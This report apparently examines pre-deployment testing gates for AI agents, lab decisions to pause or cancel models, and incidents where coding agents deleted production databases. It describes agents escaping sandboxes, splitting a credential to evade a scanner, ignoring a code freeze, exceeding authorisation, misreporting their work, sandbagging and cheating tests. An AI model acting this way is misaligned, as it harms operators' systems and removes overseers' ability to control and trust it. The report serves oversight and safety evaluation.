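Earlier in 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against misuse disabled. Compaction messages played a part in the incident, according to AISI's technical report on Astra. AISI therefore wrote such messages itself for the Astra test, so that a simulated run could begin as if the agent had already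 been working for a long time.

An operator can use the same method without running every trial for two days. The ticket company could start some trials with a summary of six failed repairs and the half-finished changes still in place. If the company rebuilds staging before every trial, it never sees how the agent deals with its own unfinished changes.

Williams and colleagues replayed only one turn at a time and found in early experiments that adding more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That result is reassuring for chat, where a reply usually doesn't change the system that the next reply depends on, but it may not hold for agents, whose actions can change that system.

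### Changes after the test

A company can retest its agent whenever it changes the model, tools or permissions, and still miss changes in behaviour that have other causes. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour over time and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions and other settings during these periods, so the study can't separate the causes. The largest changes, however, tended to come with a new model.

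A holiday sale or a new payment partner could change the mix of incidents the ticket agent handles. Each month, the company could compare recent alerts with its staged incidents and add any kind that the test lacks, so that the test continues to match the agent's current work.

### When an agent recognises a test

Conventional tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

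Some models think about being tested while they work, not only when asked. In the tests of alignment, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Astra expressed awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples when Apollo Research tested it at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI reports that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider Astra's low misbehaviour rates substantial evidence either way.

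Some gates block a model if it shows a dangerous ability, and a model could pass them by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests, and that Astra's written reasoning revealed less to monitors than Sol's. The ticket company's gate is less exposed to sandbagging because its agent gets access by doing well.

A high score can also be misleading because the model may have cheated, for example by exploiting a test instead of solving it. AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

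An agent can also pass a test by refusing the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed case. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the research tasks, and those refusals give no evidence of how the models would have behaved if they had agreed.

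### Replaying real work

Replaying past tasks addresses several of these problems at once, because the situations come from production and contain few details that reveal the test. On three measures of test awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real ones, although the gap was wider in Astra's later coding replay.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A single job can involve hundreds of commands, and each may change the result of the next. Rebuilding the exact state of every system is often impractical, and an untested agent is not allowed on the live systems.

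Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools, working from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. At first, a judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The share rose to 49.5% after they gave the imitating model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

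A convincing response can still be wrong, though. If the imitation reports that a restart worked, the judge may find that plausible even if the real service would have stayed down. The ticket company could reduce this problem by restoring a backup from the night of a past incident and running real commands on it. That costs more, but the agent then sees what its repair actually does.

Replay is also likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Old records also can't include situations that a new ability creates, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden increases in what a model can do. An operator faces this problem when it first gives an agent write access, because its records contain only work done by people or by a read-only agent.

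### Fresh tests and outside testers

Changing the test regularly stops developers from tuning an agent to known questions. OpenAI built new alignment tests after training Astra. In its tests of resistance to harmful requests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data.

Fresh questions do less to stop an agent from recognizing a test, because a new test still looks like a test. Not telling the agent about the test may not help much either. In April 2026, AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. The ticket company could mix staged alerts into the agent's normal queue, but a server called "staging-02" would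 reveal the trial.

Outside testers can try situations that the developer overlooked, as AISI did with Astra. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team had early access but tested its attacks on the released product, so OpenAI's checks had missed the flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time.

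Outside testers also have limits. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on only two of them. AISI built its supply-chain test from failures that had already occurred, and it describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent unsolved problem. AISI's live-internet incident also shows that outside testing can cause the harm it is meant to detect.

Most outsiders can't get the private records needed for a replay. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That is close enough to be useful for chat, but they caution that nobody has validated a public substitute for agents that act on other systems. An outside tester of the ticket agent would probably need the company's own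 incident records.

### Comparing the forecast with what happened

A company that deploys an agent because it passed a stress test is implicitly forecasting that the agent will fail rarely enough in production. The company can record that forecast as a number before release and check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although their method included a correction made after the model's release. They also went back and applied the method to earlier models, and the full analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations.

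The forecasts separated common problems from rare ones well, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with tests made of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time. This is evidence that a pre-deployment test built from a representative sample can predict changes better than one built from hard cases.

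The forecasts were not clearly more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The replay method was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. Its advantage was mainly in categories where behaviour changed substantially. It was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories, which are the cases where a gate matters most.

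Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. If an operator's forecasts are similarly accurate and it can tolerate a 1% failure rate, it should therefore require a rate of about 0.2% in the test. This fivefold margin would still not have covered the 21-fold error.

Williams and colleagues used the same language model graders before and after release, so if the graders miss a kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and observed rates will both be too low and the forecast will look accurate. The study also excluded coding agents and business customers from the comparison with real traffic, so it doesn't validate forecasts for agents that operate infrastructure.

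An operator can make its own comparison of predicted and actual failure rates during a canary release. Suppose the ticket company's test predicts unnecessary restarts in 1% of tasks, and the agent makes 30 in its first 1,000 tasks. The test understated the rate by a factor of about three, so the company should treat a predicted 0.8% for the next version as about 2.4% until it has improved the test. It can't calibrate predictions of database deletions this way, because it hopes never to see one. But if a permission rule prevents the agent from deleting databases, the company can compare the number of blocked attempts with the forecast.

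## Have AI labs held back models that failed their tests?

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models at least four times in 2026. Only one of these decisions, a cancelled release, was a response to poor results on tests of the model's behaviour. The other three followed misbehaviour during internal use, evidence of dangerous hacking ability, and an agent's escape from a research environment.

| What happened | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
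| --- | --- | --- |
| A long-running model got around restrictions during internal use (disclosed 20 July) | Employees' access to the model | OpenAI gives no figure |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra turned out to be possibly "critical" at hacking (July and August) | Some training, some internal use of Astra, and parts of its release | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for one large run |
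| A research model reached the internet (September) | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authorisation and misreported its work (28 September) | Its public release | For good, with GPT-6.2 Astra following 50 days later |

### A model that misbehaved after its tests

The first case is a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. It is known for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to it and monitored its actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two kinds of misbehaviour that the company's existing tests had missed.

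In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. The model ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub.

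OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, so OpenAI couldn't undo the leak. Six later record-setting entries cited the post, though the leak did little harm.

In the other incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran a test. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It openly explained, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

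OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because each step may look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause the work and ask the user whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

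OpenAI doesn't say whether it set these conditions in advance, how many misses it would have accepted, or who approved the model's return. The "low-severity" label also depends on where the model was working. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran. It might have destroyed an afternoon's work on a research machine, but it would have caused an outage on the ticket company's booking server.

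The case is better evidence for a canary release than for a stress-test gate, because OpenAI's tests missed the problem. OpenAI found it by starting with a few users and watching them.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was delayed because the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, exposed weak isolation in OpenAI's research systems, and because Astra itself was skilled at hacking.

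OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company paused after the break-in. OpenAI first stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs and evaluations then continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

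On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. This level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
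- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

With this kind of gate, a high score blocks the model until the lab strengthens the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules.

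Further tests confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It began releasing Astra two days later, initially giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

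That was 27 days after the first announcement, but it isn't clear how long the delay was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted in August that the release timing was unclear, so there is no original date to compare with. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" also has no numerical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions.

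Some of the new safeguards are specific enough for an operator to copy. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

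Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent with write access, which could delete a database in seconds. OpenAI's public version of the monitor can stop suspicious work automatically, but OpenAI warns that it will sometimes stop legitimate work too. When a customer runs Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the flagged task simply stops, so the ticket company should test what happens to its booking service if the agent stops halfway through a repair.

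### The blocking evaluation before internal use

OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". "Alignment" here means that the model does what its developers and users intend, and "blocking" means that OpenAI's own employees can't use a model that fails. This is a stress-test gate in the sense used in this report.

A new Astra model must first pass the alignment tests, then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. The restricted period would catch failures like those of the long-running model, which appeared only in use.

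In the card's three-paragraph section on internal deployment, OpenAI doesn't name the blocking tests, give their pass marks or say who can override a failure. Elsewhere, it lists tests of whether Astra respects refusals and warnings, leaves decoys alone and reports honestly when a tool is broken. Any of these might be a blocking test. OpenAI also says it strengthened its alignment "thresholds" after the Hugging Face break-in, so pass marks of some kind probably exist.

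Requiring a model to pass tests before deployment also comes too late for some risks, because the model uses tools during training and has to run to be tested. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so such a rule could not have stopped it. At that stage, OpenAI depends on isolation and monitoring.

### The September pause and how it ended

That isolation failed again in September. A research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

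The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. Before it resumed, it cut the training environments off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses.

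This was a stress test of the containment around the models, and it was useful because it exposed weaknesses. It also casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to restart its large run on 28 August. OpenAI restarted the run because new security requirements were in place, but a model got out about three weeks later. OpenAI now says that its testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

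Outsiders have checked only part of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

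### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and put it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The model had two main faults. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

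In other ways it was the better model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better and handled complex jobs by itself. It also showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. An agent should keep going when a task gets hard but stop when it reaches the limits of its authority.

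The two goals conflict because both situations look like obstacles. The ticket agent should probably try something else when its command times out, but it should stop when the payroll system refuses it access. Rewarding an agent for overcoming obstacles may also make it more likely to get around access restrictions. OpenAI has not said that this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra and is still investigating the cause.

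Suppose the ticket agent meets 100 obstacles in a month, 90 of them technical faults and 10 of them real restrictions. The old version gets past 45 of the faults and 1 of the restrictions. A more persistent version gets past 81 faults and 3 restrictions. If each extra fault it gets past saves $200, the new version saves $7,200 a month. Its two extra violations cancel out that saving if they cost $3,600 each, and one deleted database would cost far more.

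Misreporting makes this worse. If the new version reports only one of its three violations, the company sees the same number as before and concludes the update is just as safe. It then has no reason to look for the other two or repair the damage. An operator should therefore take an agent's honesty about its work as seriously as its failure rate.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its scope. A model can improve in both ways if it gets better at telling a fault from a restriction. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent without becoming correspondingly more restrained.

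### The missing threshold

The accounts by Rai, Ray and Digital Trends don't include a numerical threshold, GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores or the names of the tests it failed. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a near miss, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close it came without the threshold and scores.

It also isn't clear whether OpenAI applied a rule it had set beforehand or looked at the results and decided they were too poor. Only a rule set beforehand gives any assurance about the next model.

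The reports don't say who decided. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement as severe risks, but not a tendency to misreport work. However, when a model is very good at hacking, OpenAI counts its good behaviour as a safeguard, so the decision may have gone through the framework's usual process.

The models that OpenAI did release give some clues about its standards. Shortly after the cancellation, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs about a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for two stress tests. The figures for Astra differ slightly from those at its launch, probably because OpenAI has since revised some of the tests.

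| Model | Failures in computer-use safety tests | Attempts to get around a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol also did not try to bypass the automated reviewer of risky commands, according to Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both tests in the table, so the company doesn't require every new model to match its best one. GPT-6.1 Sol was much better than its predecessor, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in the two areas that Jain named. That pattern would fit a rule that a model must be no worse than the last version, or a stricter standard for more capable models, which can do more damage when they overstep. GPT-6.1 Astra's scores would help show which explanation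 is right, but the reports don't include them.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to its system card, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that similar scores amount to falling behind, because tests are likely to become more misleading over time and the challenge is likely to grow.

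The omission of obstacles is closely related to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have a much milder form of that fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least has a section on the problem, called "Blocker Deception", which the original card for GPT-6 Astra lacked. But OpenAI gave poor reporting as a reason for cancelling a release in September, then accepted a decline in honest reporting in November. An operator can't tell from these decisions how much misreporting OpenAI will tolerate.

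### Should the public bar be higher than the internal one?

Jain told reporters that OpenAI has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, and that the company wants development to be safe whether a model stays in-house or goes to customers. These remarks suggest that a model can be good enough for OpenAI's own staff but not for the public.

This order makes sense because a released model reaches people who may want to misuse it and works in settings the lab has never seen, while a lab can withdraw a model from its own staff within minutes. Some internal use is also necessary because the lab can't find every fault in advance, as the case of the long-running model showed.

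But these reasons mostly concern misuse and scale. They apply less to agents that overstep on their own, which can be more dangerous in internal use than in public release. Kwon and Casper pointed out that internal models may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. In the post on GitHub, the break-in at Hugging Face and the September escape, models working inside OpenAI reached outside systems. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

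A better rule would base the standard on which systems the agent can access. A lab could reasonably let staff use a model that is easier to trick into giving harmful advice than its public models, since few employees will try. It has much less reason to accept a model that goes ahead after being refused permission if that model can change the company's code or start training runs. When an agent works on live systems, the internal standard for staying in scope and reporting honestly should be at least as high as the public one, unless the lab has limited the agent's permissions enough to make up the difference.

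OpenAI's written policy is partly consistent with this view. It requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not the company plans to release them, and OpenAI said in its September statement that the risk of unauthorised action exists both inside and outside the company. The new blocking evaluation puts this into practice. But it isn't known whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed that evaluation, or whether employees kept using the model after the public release was cancelled. OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so at least some work on it continues.

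### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the new text, which Axios quotes, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe.

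The argument works if competitors would carry on regardless, are less careful, and would have enough time during the pause to get ahead. Two weeks probably isn't long enough, and OpenAI still released Astra within a month of announcing its concerns. Every lab can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses even if all of them would prefer to.

The argument is weakest when a lab can't control its model, which is also when the old promise mattered most, because carrying on is then dangerous whatever competitors do. The argument also supports continued development more than release. A lab that withholds a model but keeps working on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, loses less ground than it would by stopping altogether.

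OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two labs differ less than this suggests, because Anthropic also paused some of its cyber evaluations and training environments in 2026, and in June it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills. But without the pledge, outsiders have less basis for predicting when Anthropic would stop.

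A lab that holds back a model faces commercial pressure. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson predicts that Anthropic may want to take advantage of any delay, and that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns to catch up. However, the cancellation shows that a lab sometimes resists such incentives.

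### How much the labs' own accounts can prove

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies that made the decisions, but some of their statements are more credible than others. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that its tests missed a model's misbehaviour, or that its own agents could escape its sandboxes. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new flagship model. Jackson finds signs that investors have reacted badly to news that a lab's models are dangerous. This makes it less likely that the danger was exaggerated here to impress investors, as some people suspect labs of doing.

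Reassuring statements are harder to accept without evidence. OpenAI itself decided that the remaining incidents were low-severity, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and that training could safely resume. Outsiders would need the list of incidents to check the first claim and a definition of "sufficient" to check the second. Jackson also criticises OpenAI for apparently taking weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, so the company's silence is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

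The known cases can't establish how often labs hold models back, because outsiders may never hear about a model that a lab dropped before announcing it, or about a poor test result for a model that a lab released anyway. Outsiders also can't count how many models labs held back unnecessarily. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been one, at least for customers who would have given it narrow permissions and checked its work.

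The cancellation shows that a leading lab can withhold a finished model because of its behaviour, even if the model is more capable than the one it would have replaced. This gives operators a reason to take a lab's tests seriously, but not to rely on them for their own systems. To show that it applies its standards consistently, OpenAI would have to publish the pass marks before it tests a model and the scores afterwards, including scores for models it decides not to release.

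## Would a gate have prevented the known accidents, or do other controls matter more?

Agents have also damaged live systems during ordinary work at companies. In three well-known cases, an agent deleted a production system or database while trying to fix a smaller problem. A stress test might have exposed the problem each time, but tighter limits on the agent's access would have prevented the damage more reliably. None of the accounts below mentions the operator running a stress test beforehand, so these accidents are not evidence that such gates fail.

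### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. Four people told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026). Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". @IT, a Japanese technology site, reports that the task was a minor bug fix.

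In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026), Amazon attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened outside AWS.

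The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. The outage required both an agent that chose deletion and a role that permitted it, so removing either would have prevented the outage. Amazon's explanation covers the role but not Kiro's choice. Amazon, which sells Kiro, also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

A tester would have caught this in advance only by giving Kiro a small fault to fix in a staging copy, the engineer's actual role, and freedom to act without approval. With a narrower role, the deletion would have failed harmlessly. In the default mode, Kiro would have asked for approval first, and the tester could have refused. The tester would also have had to count a rebuild as a failure. A small staging copy may take only minutes to rebuild, so a check only of whether the service worked at the end might have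 passed the agent.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", so somebody could probably have written such a test. Whether it would have caught the problem depends on how often Kiro rebuilds the environment when given this kind of repair. With 100 independent runs, the chance of seeing this at least once is 87% if it happens in one repair out of 50, but only 10% if it happens in one out of 1,000. People outside Amazon can't infer the true rate from the accident, because they don't know how many similar repairs went well.

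### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says it was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It did this with an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file.

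When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026) advises caution about details from the chatbot, since a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. The main facts don't depend on the agent's explanation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

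Accounts differ on why the agent had this much access:

- Crane says he created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing warned him it could delete data. He says that every Railway token has full power.
- Abdelwahab says the token had the broadest of several scopes and that PocketOS could have chosen a narrower one. He concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious.
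- TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) says that PocketOS let the agent work with production-level access instead of keeping it in a test environment.

Crane and Abdelwahab may both be partly right. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list can reach only certain projects or environments. He mentions limits on the type of action only for third-party apps that a user authorises. If Crane needed the token to manage the production site's domains, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the database.

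This disagreement affects whether a gate could have helped. If TechSpot is right, PocketOS knew it was giving the agent production access and could have required a test first. If Crane is right, the company believed the agent was working in staging, so a rule about production access would not have applied.

A tester could reproduce the situation by leaving a working token in an unrelated file and giving the agent a task that fails for lack of access. OpenAI's decoy tests work similarly. If the agent uses the token in 5% of these runs, 100 runs have a 99% chance of catching this at least once. A small business like PocketOS would probably depend on Cursor or Anthropic to run these tests.

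Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that "We have evals for this." It isn't clear which evaluations he meant. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which also has to show users any destructive change before making it. But those tests don't cover another company's agent that calls Railway's API directly, as this one did.

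### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, a cloud coding platform. @IT reports that the agent wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records, during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the code. Lemkin had told the agent 11 times to change nothing. It reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

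This accident would be the easiest of the three to turn into a test. The tester declares a freeze, creates a problem whose quickest solution violates the freeze, and compares the database before and after. A hard block would stop the agent after one violation.

The 11 instructions also show why repeating a rule adds little protection. The agent can set them all aside for the same reason, for instance because it sees the change as a repair that the freeze doesn't cover. Repetition would help much more if the instructions failed independently. If each had a 90% chance of working, all 11 would then fail only once in 100 billion attempts. The agent also has to choose to follow an instruction in the prompt, whereas a read-only database account would have enforced the freeze whatever the agent concluded.

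### Amazon's sign-off rule

Another response to accidents like these is to have an experienced person approve changes. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website went down for nearly six hours, and shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that, according to the newspaper, someone deleted a reference to AI from a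 meeting document beforehand.

Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need such a sign-off. In *Correcting the Financial Times report about recent Amazon.com service incidents and AI* (2026), it also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The reset could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the two reviews applied to every change, whether or not AI was used.

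None of these accounts compares the number of outages before and after the new reviews, so their effect is unknown. A simple comparison wouldn't establish it either, because companies tend to tighten their rules after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably be better even without the new rules.

A sign-off on AI-assisted changes probably would not have stopped the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, either. Amazon says that an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The engineer might not have labelled the change as AI-assisted, and the reviewer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the error.

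Reviews also take staff time. If engineers submit 200 changes a day and each review takes 20 minutes, the company needs more than eight full-time reviewers. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, makes this criticism of the peer review that AWS introduced for production access after the Kiro outage, because it relies on staff whom Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

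### Limiting what the agent can do

A gate depends on predicting how the agent will behave. Run-time controls, which act while the agent is working, can limit damage even when the agent does something nobody predicted.

Narrow permissions are the most direct of these controls. A role that could edit Cost Explorer's settings but not delete its environment would have stopped Kiro. Crane similarly argues from his own case that system prompt instructions are advisory, and that tokens and programming interfaces should enforce the rules instead.

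People often don't know what permissions they have granted, which weakens permissions as a control. Amazon's engineer had a broader role than expected, and Crane says he didn't know what his token could do.

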